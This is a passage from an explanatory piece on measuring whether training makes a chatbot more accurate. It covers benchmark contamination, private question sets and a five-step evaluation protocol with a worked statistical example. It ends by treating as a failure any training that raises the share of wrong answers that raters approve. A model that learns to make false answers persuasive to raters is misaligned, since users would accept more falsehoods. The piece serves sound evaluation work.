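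Public questions can also leak into training data, and Epoch AI suspects this happened with the model Qwen3-Max-Instruct. A private set avoids this problem but gets less outside scrutiny, so its answers need more auditing. The developer can let people or AI agents challenge the stored answers with evidence, as Huang and colleagues did. However, the corrections will favour one version of the chatbot unless replies from both versions have the same chance of overturning an answer.

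### A short protocol

1. Before anyone sees results, fix the questions, the definition of "correct", the smallest gain worth having and the method of analysis. Decide how to count "I don't know", "cannot assess" and unanswerable questions.
2. Have both versions answer the same 500 fresh questions under the same settings.
3. Have specialists judge all the replies without knowing the version, with the same specialist judging both replies to a question.
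4. Have ordinary raters judge the same replies. Comparing their ratings with the specialists' verdicts gives new values of e0 and e1 for each version.
5. Report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, the difference in accuracy with an interval based on questions, and the result with each specialist left out.

Suppose the smallest gain worth having is 5 points. If a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong, 500 questions give an interval of about ±4 points. A measured gain of 10 points would then be a success. A measured gain of zero would be a failure, because even the top of the interval is below 5. A gain of 3 points would be inconclusive, and the developer would need more questions.

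Training should also count as a failure if it increases the share of replies that are wrong but approved, even if accuracy rises, because people would then accept more false answers from the chatbot. With accuracy of 60 percent and an e0 of 0.4, that share is 0.4 · 0.4, or 16 percent. If accuracy rises to 70 percent but e0 rises to 0.65, the share rises to 0.3 · 0.65, or 19.5 percent.
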